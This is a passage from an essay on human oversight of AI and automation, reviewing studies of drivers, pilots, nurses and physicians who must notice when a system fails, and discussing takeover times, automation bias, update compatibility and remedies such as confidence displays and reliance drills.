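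Suppose a colleague has seen the pump work without error for months and puts the chance of a faulty sensor at 1 in 10,000. For her, the cut has a surprisal of about 6.6 bits, slightly higher than for the first nurse. Yet her belief in a fault rises only to about 0.5%, and the divergence is about 0.02 bits. She explains the cut away, which is reasonable given what she believed beforehand.

Explaining away the cuts soon stops being reasonable if the evidence accumulates. If each further cut were independent evidence, a second would raise the nurse's belief in a fault to about 20% and a third to about 93%. If she still explained away the third, she would be keeping her frame longer than her trust in the pump could justify. In practice, successive cuts for one patient are not independent, because a real fall in blood sugar could cause all of them. She would therefore need different evidence,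 such as a blood sample.

### When a driver begins to react

*Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conflicts* (Engström et al., 2024) uses surprise to model when drivers begin to react. In a laboratory, an experimenter can measure reaction time from the moment a light comes on, but traffic often has no such moment because the car ahead may slow gradually or a cyclist may drift across the lane.

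Engström and colleagues' model starts from what the driver expects, for example that the car ahead will keep its speed. As that car slows, evidence against this belief accumulates, and the driver responds once there is enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a driver needs 6 bits of evidence before braking. Hard braking by the car ahead might supply 1 bit every tenth of a second, so the driver would react after 0.6 seconds. If gentle slowing supplied 0.2 bits every tenth of a second, the reaction would take 3 seconds. They fitted a simpler version of the model to recordings of real crashes and near-crashes.

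If they are right, a developer cannot look up a single driver reaction time and put it in a safety case, because the time depends on what the driver expected and how quickly the evidence builds up. A driver who is looking elsewhere collects none of that evidence. The first visible sign of the machine's error may also come some time after the error itself. For example, a car's AI component may misjudge a bend well before the car starts to leave its lane, and the driver cannot react to the misjudgement itself.

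### Stages of error handling

Reacting is only part of dealing with an error. Adelard divides the work into stages, which come down to five:

1. Suspecting a problem: the operator feels that something may be wrong.
2. Confirming an error: the operator establishes that an output, or the system's general behaviour, is wrong, perhaps without knowing why.
3. Explaining it: someone locates the error and identifies its causes.
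4. Containing it: someone stops the error from doing more harm, although it may still be present in the system.
5. Correcting it: someone changes the system so that the same error does not happen again.

Adelard also includes reporting, because the person who suspects or confirms an error may not be able to deal with it. A nurse can suspect a dose is wrong and contain the error within minutes, but the manufacturer may need months to explain and correct it. A safety case should therefore specify who is responsible for each stage.

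The stages need not happen in this order. A nurse who strongly suspects an overdose may need to reduce the dose before she can confirm the error. Adelard wants operators to challenge the system whenever they are uneasy, even if an investigation later finds no fault. If a hospital treats such challenges as mistakes, its nurses may wait until they are certain, which may be too late.

### Wrong outputs that look right

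A wrong but plausible output gives no cue, so the operator may never suspect a problem and the later stages may never begin. Suppose a patient needs 4 units of insulin an hour but the pump delivers 3, which is normal for many similar patients. If a working pump would be just as likely to show this dose, the divergence is zero. Even a rested, well-trained nurse who is watching closely can miss the error.

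Even if something else makes the operator uneasy, confirmation can fail, because she may look at the dose, find it reasonable and drop the matter. Hours later the patient's blood sugar may have risen enough to worry her, but an infection would also explain the rise, and she may treat the patient for one while the pump keeps giving too little insulin.

Displaying the pump's confidence might not reliably provide the missing cue. Adelard warns that an AI component's confidence value is at best an approximation and should not be read as a probability. The value usually comes from the component itself or depends on its outputs, so when the pump's dose is wrong, its confidence value may be wrong too. An automatic dose limit can contain some errors that nobody suspects, but a limit wide enough to allow every dose patients may need will also allow many plausible wrong ones.

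Scheduled checks are more promising, because the nurse does not have to suspect anything before she makes them. Adelard notes that people can detect AI errors by finding discrepancies during periodic checks as well as by seeing unexpected behaviour. If the nurse sends a blood sample to the laboratory every two hours and compares the result with the pump's reading, she can discover a faulty sensor even when every dose has looked normal. A sample would less directly reveal that the pump had read the blood sugar correctly but chosen a poor dose, so she would also need to work out the dose independently from time to time. An error that starts just after a check can continue until the next one, so checks must be frequent enough for her to act before the patient comes to harm.

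## Simulator and test-track experiments with automation that fails

Researchers can test these theories by letting a machine work well for a while, making it fail, and recording what the operator does. They mostly use simulators and closed tracks, because a real failure in traffic or in the air could kill someone. They have mostly studied drivers and pilots.

### Drivers who hit an obstacle in plain view

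*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 106 Volvo employees, none of whom worked on automated driving. Each supervised a test car that steered and kept its distance almost perfectly while following another vehicle around a test track for half an hour at up to 70 km/h. The vehicle ahead then swerved around a stationary obstacle, either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag, revealing it about three seconds before the test car would reach it. The drivers had also had a brief view of the obstacle from a bend, more than ten seconds before they reached it.

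In the first experiment, 30 drivers received only short instructions to supervise, and the test car braked for the obstacle by itself. Six drivers steered away, one was asleep, and eleven had at some point taken their eyes off the road for more than eight seconds.

For the other 76 drivers the car did not brake, and they had to steer or brake to avoid a crash. The researchers prepared them more thoroughly and added warnings:

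| Preparation | Warnings during the drive | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-page manual | For looking away | 16 | 5 |
| Classroom training | For looking away | 30 | 7 |
| Classroom training | For looking away or letting go of the wheel | 30 | 9 |

In all, 21 of the 76 drivers (28%) crashed. The differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. Sixty of the drivers had been told explicitly in classroom training that the car did not detect objects on the road, and 16 of them still hit one.

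The warnings kept drivers' eyes on the road. Shortly before the obstacle, drivers who received them were looking ahead 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. In the group told to keep their hands on the wheel, most of those who crashed were holding it as they approached. In interviews, the drivers who crashed mostly said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle, or had realised too late that it would not. One recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". On a scale from 1 to 7, those who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 on average, while the rest rated it at 3.8.

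### Expectation and attention

Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reviewed the videos of the same 76 drivers and timed when they first showed surprise, put their hands on the wheel, steered and braked. They also classified 46 drivers as having had high trust that the car would handle the obstacle, and 26 as having had low trust. All 21 crashes involved drivers with high trust.

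High-trust and low-trust drivers showed surprise at about the same time, typically 7.5 seconds before reaching the obstacle. But high-trust drivers typically began to steer only 1.1 seconds before reaching it, compared with 1.9 seconds for low-trust drivers, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h. The hands-on-wheel rule did not make drivers steer earlier. About half of those who crashed never steered.

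Drivers' expectations can explain this delay. A driver who expects to steer has a reason to act as soon as she sees the obstacle, but one who expects the car to brake may wait as the obstacle gets closer, because she can't tell whether the car is about to brake. She has evidence that her expectation was wrong only after the car should have braked, and by then most of the three seconds have passed.

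Attention still played some part. Just before the obstacle came into view, the drivers who later crashed were looking at the road about 70% of the time, and the others about 86%. In the experiment with classroom training, 38% of those who crashed glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who did not. They all looked at the obstacle at some point while it was visible, but some may have taken in less of what was happening. The trust ratings are also weaker evidence than they seem, because drivers gave them after the event. Someone who has just hit a rubbish bag may report high trust to explain why they did nothing.

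*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a more recent simulator experiment, also measured when drivers looked at a hazard separately from when they responded to it. Drivers met hazards such as a pedestrian stepping into the road, both while driving themselves and while supervising a car that steered and controlled its speed. Automation had almost no measurable effect on how soon they first looked at the hazard. The one significant difference was for a pedestrian who never stepped out, and the researchers suspect it was a fluke. But drivers began to respond significantly later, and closer to a collision, when supervising the automation than when driving themselves.

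Unmet expectations can slow people's responses even when they have no automation to rely on. In a virtual driving task, Massironi, Petilli and colleagues (2025), in *Prepared for the expected but unready for the unexpected*, found that people braked more slowly when their expectations about distractions were not met, but kept to their lane more precisely.

These results limit what developers can claim from a camera that checks whether drivers are watching the road. Its records can support the claim that drivers will be in a position to notice an obstacle, but not that they will understand that the car is not going to avoid it. Similarly, a nurse might watch a pump deliver a strange dose and assume that the pump was about to correct itself.

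Operators in control rooms and on flight decks seem to have a similar problem. Victor and colleagues compare their results with a meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and others, which pooled 18 experiments from process control, aviation and other supervisory work. In those experiments, more automation improved routine performance but left operators less aware of the situation and less able to recover when something went wrong.

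### How long drivers need to take over

Victor's test car never issued a takeover request. Other systems let the driver read or watch a film until the system reaches its limits and issues a request, so their developers need to know how much warning to give. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) pooled 129 experiments with 4,556 participants. It defined takeover time as the time from the request, or from the critical event if there was no request, until the driver braked, steered or pressed a button.

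The experiments produced 520 average takeover times, one for each group of drivers and set of conditions. These averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds. They ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, and the longest came from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

In experiments that compared a short warning with a long one, drivers took an average of 1.35 seconds longer to take over after the long warning. Drivers with time to spare may check the mirrors or shift in their seat before they take the wheel. The average takeover time therefore depends partly on how urgent the researchers made the situation.

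Other conditions also change it. Holding a phone or another device added 1.33 seconds. Drivers were a full second faster the second time they had to take over than the first. In the statistical model that Zhang and colleagues fitted, such effects multiply. An urgent request with a sound, made to a driver who is looking at a fixed screen, gives an estimated average of 2.15 seconds. A handheld device multiplies this by 1.26 and nearby traffic by 1.20, so a driver holding a phone in traffic would need

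2.15 × 1.26 × 1.20 ≈ 3.25 seconds.

A developer can't justify giving drivers seven seconds of warning by pointing out that this is more than twice the average response time, because the drivers who crash will be the slow ones. The figure of 1.45 seconds doesn't show how slow they are either, since it measures the spread between group averages, and individuals also vary within each group.

Takeover times tend to have a long tail on the slow side. To see what this can do, suppose that the logarithm of an individual driver's takeover time follows a bell curve, with a median time of 2.4 seconds and a standard deviation of 0.5 on the logarithmic scale. These figures are invented, but they give an average of

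2.4 × e^(0.5²/2) ≈ 2.72 seconds,

the same as in the meta-analysis. The chance that a driver needs more than t seconds is then

P(T > t) = 1 − Φ(ln(t/2.4) / 0.5),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For seven seconds this comes to about 1.6%, or one takeover in 62. For ten seconds it is about 0.2%, or one in 460.

Some drivers do not respond at all, and the experiments leave them out of their averages. If 2% of drivers never respond, the average among those who do is still 2.72 seconds, but the chance that a driver has not taken over after ten seconds is about 2.2%. Almost all of that comes from the drivers who never respond, and a longer warning would not help them. To be safe with those drivers, a car has to be able to stop by itself.

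Small experiments cannot rule out such failures. Many of the pooled studies had only about 20 participants. If each driver has a probability p of failing to take over in time, the chance that all 20 succeed is (1 − p)^20, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 14%. A study in which all 20 drivers succeed is therefore compatible with a failure rate of one in eight. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000, a developer would need to test about 3,000 drivers and see no failures.

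Zhang and colleagues warn that their results cannot establish a safe warning time or predict crashes. They measured only how quickly drivers acted, and a driver who jerks the wheel within a second of a takeover request may cause the accident the request was meant to prevent.

### SafeSCAD and the prediction of takeovers

SafeSCAD, a project in the University of York's assurance programme, trained a neural network to predict how a driver busy with another task would take over from the automation, including how long the driver would take. *Assurance of AI and autonomous technology in complex environments* (Preston, Sujan and Habli, 2025) describes it in a review of 22 such projects. If the network predicted a slow response, the car could in principle warn the driver earlier or slow down.

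The network that predicts takeover time is itself an AI component, and underestimating the time is much more dangerous than overestimating it. Suppose the car will reach its limit in eight seconds. If the network predicts nine seconds for a driver who needs four, the car slows down unnecessarily, but if it predicts four seconds for a driver who needs nine, the car may crash. High average accuracy would not rule out frequent underestimates for slow drivers, because most drivers are quick and a network could score well by predicting a quick takeover for everyone. The safety case needs to report how often the network mistakes a slow driver for a quick one. The network is also likely to have the fewest training examples of slow takeovers.

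The SafeSCAD team also used formal analysis to measure the network's aleatory uncertainty, which is the variation that would remain however much data the team collected. For example, the same driver may respond in three seconds one day and five the next. This measure is useful, but it does not cover uncertainty about kinds of driver absent from the network's training data.

Preston and colleagues object to the project's description of its framework as "human-centred". The project team involved users in the evaluation, but Preston and colleagues think the team concentrated on the interaction between one person and the algorithm and did not start from the wider setting in which people would use it. Predicting how fast a driver will respond to a request would also not help the drivers in Victor's experiment, because their car did not detect the obstacle and so did not issue a request.

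### Pilots in rehearsed and unrehearsed emergencies

Pilots train for emergencies far more than drivers do. In 2013 Steve Casner of NASA and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, used a realistic simulator to test how well eighteen working Boeing 747 pilots handled emergencies that differed from the usual drill. When the researchers presented emergencies in the form practised in training, all eighteen pilots responded correctly every time, according to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a summary from the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society. When the same emergencies occurred in different circumstances, the pilots often struggled or made critical errors.

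Geven's explanation was that pilots in these drills know which emergency is coming, so they practise responding to it but not recognising it. If he is right, a perfect score in a scheduled test is evidence that an operator can carry out an intervention, but little evidence that they would recognise when one is needed. A hospital that runs the same announced overdose drill every year would have the same problem.

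Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, noted that Casner's team had not reported checking whether the pilots were surprised. In their own experiment, which included such a check, pilots followed the recovery procedure less closely when a stall was unexpected. Each pilot met an identical stall twice, once with a warning and once without, and half met the unannounced stall first. To disguise the unannounced stall, the researchers told pilots that the session would now turn to illusions of movement, and asked them to rate their motion sickness on a scale near the throttle just as the stall began.

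The sickness scale also drew the pilots' eyes away from the instruments, but only in the unannounced stall, so distraction may explain part of the difference.

### Training for surprise

Landman's group then tested unpredictable, varied practice as a remedy. They gave twenty airline pilots about half an hour of practice with engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft, a type that few of them flew regularly. Ten pilots repeated each failure in a block and knew beforehand what would go wrong. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order, with changes in the wind and in the side and timing of the failure. They knew only that something would fail, and learned what it had been after their first attempt.

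The pilots with unpredictable practice took longer to identify the failures during training but did better in the test. The test took place at an unfamiliar airport with a crosswind. One engine gradually lost power, and the rudder later lost most of its effect. Nine of the ten pilots with unpredictable practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. Four of the pilots with predictable practice lost control in the air.

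The benefit seems to have been specific to the kind of problem the pilots had practised. When both groups had earlier faced a different surprise, an airspeed indicator that slowly drifted from the true speed, the unpredictable practice gave no significant advantage. It had apparently taught pilots how an aircraft behaves with uneven thrust, rather than a general skill of coping with the unexpected. The groups were also small, and because the test came straight after the practice, nobody knows how long the advantage would last.

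This evidence supports giving operators of an AI component varied practice with the kinds of failure its developers already know about. It gives much less reason to think that such practice would prepare them for a failure unlike any of these.

### From the experiment to service

Victor's drivers knew they were in a study, had two members of the research team in the car with them, and saw no traffic other than the vehicle ahead. This could have made them more alert than ordinary owners, because people who volunteer for an experiment expect something to happen. It could also have made them less careful, and some of those who hit the rubbish bag said that a crash in a controlled test would probably not have been dangerous. As Volvo employees, they may also have trusted a Volvo more than other people would. The 28% crash rate therefore cannot be used as an estimate of the rate on public roads,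 which could be higher or lower.

Tests in traffic remove some of these problems and introduce others. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues took professional driving assessors into real traffic jams in a Wizard of Oz vehicle, in which a person secretly or openly plays the part of the automation. The assessors thought aloud as they supervised the system and responded to takeover requests. One theme in their comments was that they needed to stay continuously aware of the situation before they could trust the system or act. But the study had only eight participants, all of whom train driving examiners. Victor's experiments also used a Wizard of Oz vehicle, with a safety driver in the back seat. Researchers using such a vehicle can choose a failure and repeat it exactly, but they test only the errors they thought of, and an AI component may make others.

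Failures are also far more frequent in experiments than in service. Victor's drivers met an obstacle after half an hour. If an owner's car needed the driver to intervene once every 500 hours, failures would be a thousand times rarer than in that experiment. Many takeover experiments make each participant take over several times. People are about a second faster on their second attempt, so averages from these experiments will tend to underestimate how long drivers take to respond when they meet their first failure after a year. But having met one failure does not guarantee that a driver will be ready for the next. In Victor's second experiment the car drifted out of its lane after 15 minutes, and six of the 16 drivers did nothing. Fifteen minutes later, five of the 16 hit the bag.

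A further difficulty with simulators is that drivers are in no physical danger. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may give inaccurate takeover times but still correctly show which conditions make drivers slower. If so, a developer could use simulator results to choose between two warning designs, but not to estimate the probability of a timely takeover. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues likewise say in *Automation Aftereffects* that it is unknown how far simulator findings about worse driving after a period of automation apply to real roads.

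Long, uneventful use is the hardest condition to reproduce. After half an hour, a quarter of Victor's trained drivers relied on a car that they had been told would not avoid obstacles. Owners have months to form the same expectation, and *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation*, from the American insurers' road-safety institute (IIHS), reports that attention declines with familiarity. Owners might also learn a system's weaknesses from its small mistakes, which participants in a short test have no time to do. A developer could lend people the car for a month before testing them, but some owners will drive for years before the car first fails to brake.

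## Experiments in which AI advice turns out wrong

Victor's drivers supervised a machine that was already carrying them towards an obstacle. A clinician who only receives advice from an AI system seems to have an easier job, because she can reject a wrong answer by giving a different one. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 physicians classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal while the AI advising them got steadily worse.

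### A failing adviser on heart sounds

Eighteen of the 48 participants were final-year medical students. Each participant worked through 40 recordings in four blocks of ten. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, but they had scripted its recommendations. These were right for 90% of the recordings in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, the researchers also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as an extra clue that the system had broken down.

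With the AI's advice, participants classified 81% of the recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. Half of them had to answer before they saw the AI's answer, and these unaided answers did not get significantly worse. In the last three blocks participants did better than the AI, so they were correcting some of its mistakes, but their final answers were less accurate than the unaided ones. In the last block the AI always gave the wrong one of two possible answers, so participants agreed with it 42% of the time.

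Few of them realised that the AI had become less reliable. Six of the 48 mentioned it afterwards, and when the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed this one. Average trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Participants' confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust did, even though their unaided answers had not got worse. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led physicians to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

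Making people answer first is a form of forced reflection, a rule that makes them think about a case before they rely on the AI. In the last block, 52% of final answers were correct among people who had answered first, compared with 65% among those who saw the AI's answer straight away. With only two groups of 24 people and ten recordings each, this is weak evidence that answering first does harm, but the trial does not support a safety case that relies on answering first.

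Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and the AI together should do better than the AI alone, or at least as well as the person alone. Their participants failed the first standard while the AI was working well, scoring 81% with a system that was right 90% of the time, and failed the second once the AI was working badly. A developer who claims that "a physician reviews every output" should therefore state which standard the review should meet.

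### Expertise, training and feedback

Automation bias means following a machine's advice, or failing to act because it gave no prompt, when other available information shows that the machine is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment on this bias by Dratsch and colleagues. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

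Experience seems to help, though it's unclear how much. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans on which an AI had marked aneurysms that were not there. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as unremarkable without the AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable in both cases. But each of these percentages comes from only 30 readings, and the experienced radiologists in Dratsch's larger experiment were also substantially affected. A hospital that puts senior staff in charge of an AI system probably reduces the problem but does not eliminate it.

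People can follow most of an AI's mistakes and still do better with it than without it. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* reports that AI raised readers' scores from 69% to 90%, on a measure where guessing scores 50%. The AI was wrong in 12% of cases, and readers accepted 70% of its misses and about three-quarters of its false alarms. Agreement between readers also rose, from 26% to 72%. Much of this agreement must be on correct answers, but people who rely on the same AI can also agree on its mistakes.

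Training does not remove the effect either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half of the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning across all six cases, compared with 85% for the group with error-free advice, and the gap was 14 points after statistical adjustment. If the adjusted gap came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, the gap on those cases was about 28 points. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether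 bad advice was worse than none.

*Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether clinicians learn from results, using 223 people who said they were practising doctors. Each saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive. For each patient, the doctor decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered. The labels were meaningless, because the drug worked equally well in both groups.

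In the first experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. Doctors gave it to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients but only 56% of the others. In the second experiment, 70% of patients recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was zero. Doctors still rated its effectiveness at 68 out of 100 for one group and 47 for the other.

To discover that the drug was useless, the doctors had to compare treated patients with untreated ones, but they treated 78% of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients, leaving only six or seven untreated. A nurse who accepts almost every dose has the same problem, because she rarely sees what a different dose would have done. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to the AI may have been sensible when the disease was unfamiliar and nobody had described the system as experimental, but they still think the doctors should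 have judged the drug by the recoveries they saw.

### Rare errors

Like the driving experiments, these trials contained far more failures than operators are likely to meet in service, and people are worse at finding rare things. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports an experiment in which data labellers missed a larger share of targets as the targets became rarer. In one version, where one item in ten was a target, individuals missed more than half of the targets. The labellers were looking for rare items in data, not rare mistakes by an AI, so the result is only indirect evidence about oversight, but an operator who checks an AI's outputs is also searching for rare items.

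Signal detection theory, the mathematics of telling signals from noise, shows that even a perfectly rational checker would behave like this. Suppose a nurse scores how odd each dose looks. Correct doses have scores that follow a bell curve around 0, and wrong doses have scores around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. If a fraction p of doses are wrong and she wants to make as few mistakes as possible, she should challenge a dose when its score is above

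c = 1 + ½ ln[(1 − p)/p].

When half of the doses are wrong, she challenges anything above 1 and misses 16% of the errors. When one in ten is wrong, her threshold rises to about 2.1 and she misses 54%. When one in a hundred is wrong, she misses 90%. Her ability to tell good doses from bad is the same in all three cases. A miss rate from a trial with errors in half the cases therefore can't be used unadjusted in a safety case for a system that rarely fails.

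A missed overdose is much worse than a needless challenge. If the nurse treats it as 99 times worse and one dose in a hundred is wrong, her threshold falls back to 1, and she again misses only 16% of the errors. But she also challenges 16% of the correct doses, which comes to about 19 needless challenges for every error she catches, more than most hospitals would tolerate for long.

Asking several people and taking the majority view can make matters worse. In the labelling experiment, pooling more judgements usually reduced misses, but it increased them where individuals already missed more than half. The arithmetic is simple. If three nurses each independently miss 60% of wrong doses, a majority vote misses

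3 × 0.6² × 0.4 + 0.6³ ≈ 65%.

If one objection is enough to stop a dose, the three miss only 0.6³, or about 22%, of wrong doses, but they will also stop more correct ones.

### Updates that break expectations

*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) introduced the idea that a more accurate AI can make a human-AI team perform worse. In its example, a doctor has learned over a year that she can trust an AI's predictions for elderly patients. The developer then replaces the AI with a version that is more accurate overall but makes its mistakes on elderly patients, and the doctor keeps trusting its predictions for them.

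In one experiment, people played an online game in which they decided whether objects were defective. An AI recommended an answer, and players could either accept it or have the correct answer computed. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents, accepting a wrong one cost 16, and computing earned nothing. At first the AI was right 80% of the time, and its mistakes followed a simple rule, such as erring on every blue square. Halfway through the 150 rounds, some players received an updated AI that was right 85% of the time but made new mistakes. These players did worse than those who kept the old version.

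The game's payments show how this can happen. A player who has learned the rule computes the 20 objects in every 100 on which the AI errs, accepts the rest and earns 80 × 4 = 320 cents. Suppose that the update's 15 errors all fall among the objects she still accepts. She now earns

65 × 4 − 15 × 16 = 20 cents,

until she learns the new rule. If the 15 errors had been among the old 20, her habits would still have earned 320 cents.

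Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as the share of cases the old version got right that the new one also gets right. If the old version got 80 cases right and the new one gets 65 of those right, compatibility is 65/80, or 0.81. They trained classifiers on real data about reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first with 200 examples and then with 5,000. The second version was always better overall, but average compatibility ranged from 0.76 to 0.40. At 0.40, the new version fails on 60% of the cases the old one got right.

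Their remedy is to retrain with a penalty on new errors. If L is the usual training loss and D is the same loss counted only on examples that the old version got right, the developer minimises

L + λD,

where a larger λ puts more weight on compatibility. Some compatibility cost little accuracy in their tests, though insisting on a lot of it could cost more. A hospital could reasonably ask a pump's manufacturer for the compatibility score of each update, broken down by type of patient.

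Later work suggests that users need to know about an update as well. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) warns that users may defer to a new version just because it is the newest, and reports that performance recovers only gradually after an update. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) found in chat logs that people who had settled into fixed ways of phrasing requests to GPT-3.5 began to vary them again when they moved to GPT-4, much as new users do. Those people had chosen to switch, whereas a nurse whose pump updates overnight may have no reason to try different ways of using it again.

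People also find real errors harder to learn than blue squares. In *Advancing Human-AI Complementarity* (2022), people used an AI to help find stalled blood vessels in videos, and 72% said they did not know or were unsure what kinds of errors it made. Most thought it erred equally on stalled and flowing vessels, even in groups whose AI made one kind of error more often.

### Guessing where an AI will succeed

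Even when an AI has not been updated, operators have to generalise from what they have seen it do. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied how people generalise in this way. They asked people how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how it had answered a different question, and asked again. The survey collected almost 19,000 such pairs of questions. When the pairs were chosen at random, people usually did not change their minds. In a model fitted to the survey responses, a wrong answer was more likely to change someone's belief than a right one.

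In one hypothetical example, a weaker model can do only arithmetic, while a stronger one can also do multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who sees each model succeed at arithmetic might trust the weaker one only with arithmetic and the stronger one with all of mathematics. If she then asks the stronger model equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it gets a third of them wrong, while the weaker model, which she asks only arithmetic, gets none wrong. The stronger model is at least as good on every question, but she gets worse results from it because she also asks it questions it can't answer.

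Vafa and colleagues then compared eight language models, using their model of human beliefs in place of real users. GPT-4 matched people's expectations best when a wrong answer was treated as no worse than a missed opportunity, but worst when users needed to be 99% confident before relying on a model. The second result is fragile, since GPT-4 scored 0.379 and the best model 0.392, and all eight models are now old. The argument about choosing the wrong questions doesn't depend on that result.

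People also seem to form one overall opinion of an AI. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026), participants carried expectations from their most recent task into the next one, even when they had reason to start afresh. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) cites evidence from Dreyfuss and Raux that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for language models too. If so, a mistake on a task humans find easy should damage trust particularly badly.

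Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested that prediction with 577 people. Participants watched an AI attempt ten diagrams. It failed at either the easiest or the hardest one, three or five of them. Participants then bid for the chance to use the AI on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for success. Mistakes on easy diagrams did not lower bids significantly more than mistakes on hard ones.

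The number of mistakes had a small effect on bids, which averaged 27 cents after one mistake and 21 cents after five. If the AI's record had continued, the chance to use it would have been worth 45 cents and 25 cents respectively. Participants also had to write the instructions for the AI, so doubts about their own skill may have held their bids down. Even so, a fall of 6 cents where the record suggested 20 looks like what Lee and See call poor resolution, which can lead an operator to trust a good system too little and a bad one too much. *Transparent systems, opaque results* describes a similar pattern in other research on automated diagnosis, where people rely more on better systems, but by less than the improvement warrants.

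### Testing the remedies

Showing the AI's confidence has produced some of the more encouraging results. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations, and planted errors in three of the recommendations. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a traffic-light colour. That group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The rating averaged the output of three language models from different families, so it did not depend only on the model that had made the mistake. Qazi and colleagues tested the two cues together, so the study does not show whether the traffic light would have worked by itself.

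*Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making* found a less clear benefit for pharmacists checking whether a filled prescription contained the right drug. They were correct 91.3% of the time without help, 93.1% with an AI that displayed its uncertainty and 94.2% with one that did not. But when the drug was wrong and the AI rightly rejected it, they also rejected it 96.1% of the time with the uncertainty display and 91.8% without it. When the drug was right, they did better without the display. If dispensing the wrong drug is much worse than a delay, the uncertainty display may be safer despite its lower overall score.

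There is less evidence on the effect of explanations. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 57 studies, mentions two in which adding explanations or integrating the AI better into people's work did not change how much they relied on it. Anthis and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations helped people rely on AI appropriately. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy in radiology* points out that most trials of AI-supported diagnosis have neglected how explanations affect physicians' decisions.

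Before the heart-sound trial, *To Trust or to Think* (2021) concluded that forced reflection can reduce over-reliance on AI. The trial's result may have differed because Schlicker's participants rated their own ability to interpret heart sounds at only 3 out of 5. Someone who commits to an answer but has little confidence in it may still abandon it when the AI gives a different one. If so, forced reflection should work best where operators have good reason to trust their own judgement, which a developer could test.

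*Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that telling people the AI makes mistakes had little immediate effect. In its third experiment, participants classified images of cells, and the AI gave wrong advice on one type of image. Participants who were warned misclassified 32% of these images, compared with 35% for those who were not warned and 4% for a group without AI. The warning seemed to have more effect in a second phase, when the error rates were 15% for the warned group, 24% for the unwarned group and 6% for the group without AI.

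A more demanding idea is to insert errors deliberately. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (2024) proposes secretly altering an AI's advice and checking whether users reject the altered version. The paper presents this as a way to detect over-reliance, but drills might also reduce it by making errors more common. In the signal detection example, if drills raised the share of wrong doses from one in a hundred to one in ten, the nurse would miss 54% of them instead of 90%. The pump would have to withhold every drill dose she failed to catch. The planted errors would also need to resemble real ones, or nurses could learn to recognise the drills and pass them without getting any better at catching the pump's own errors. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) likewise gave participants AI-written plans with plausible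 mistakes instead of obvious ones.

### From giving advice to running the pump

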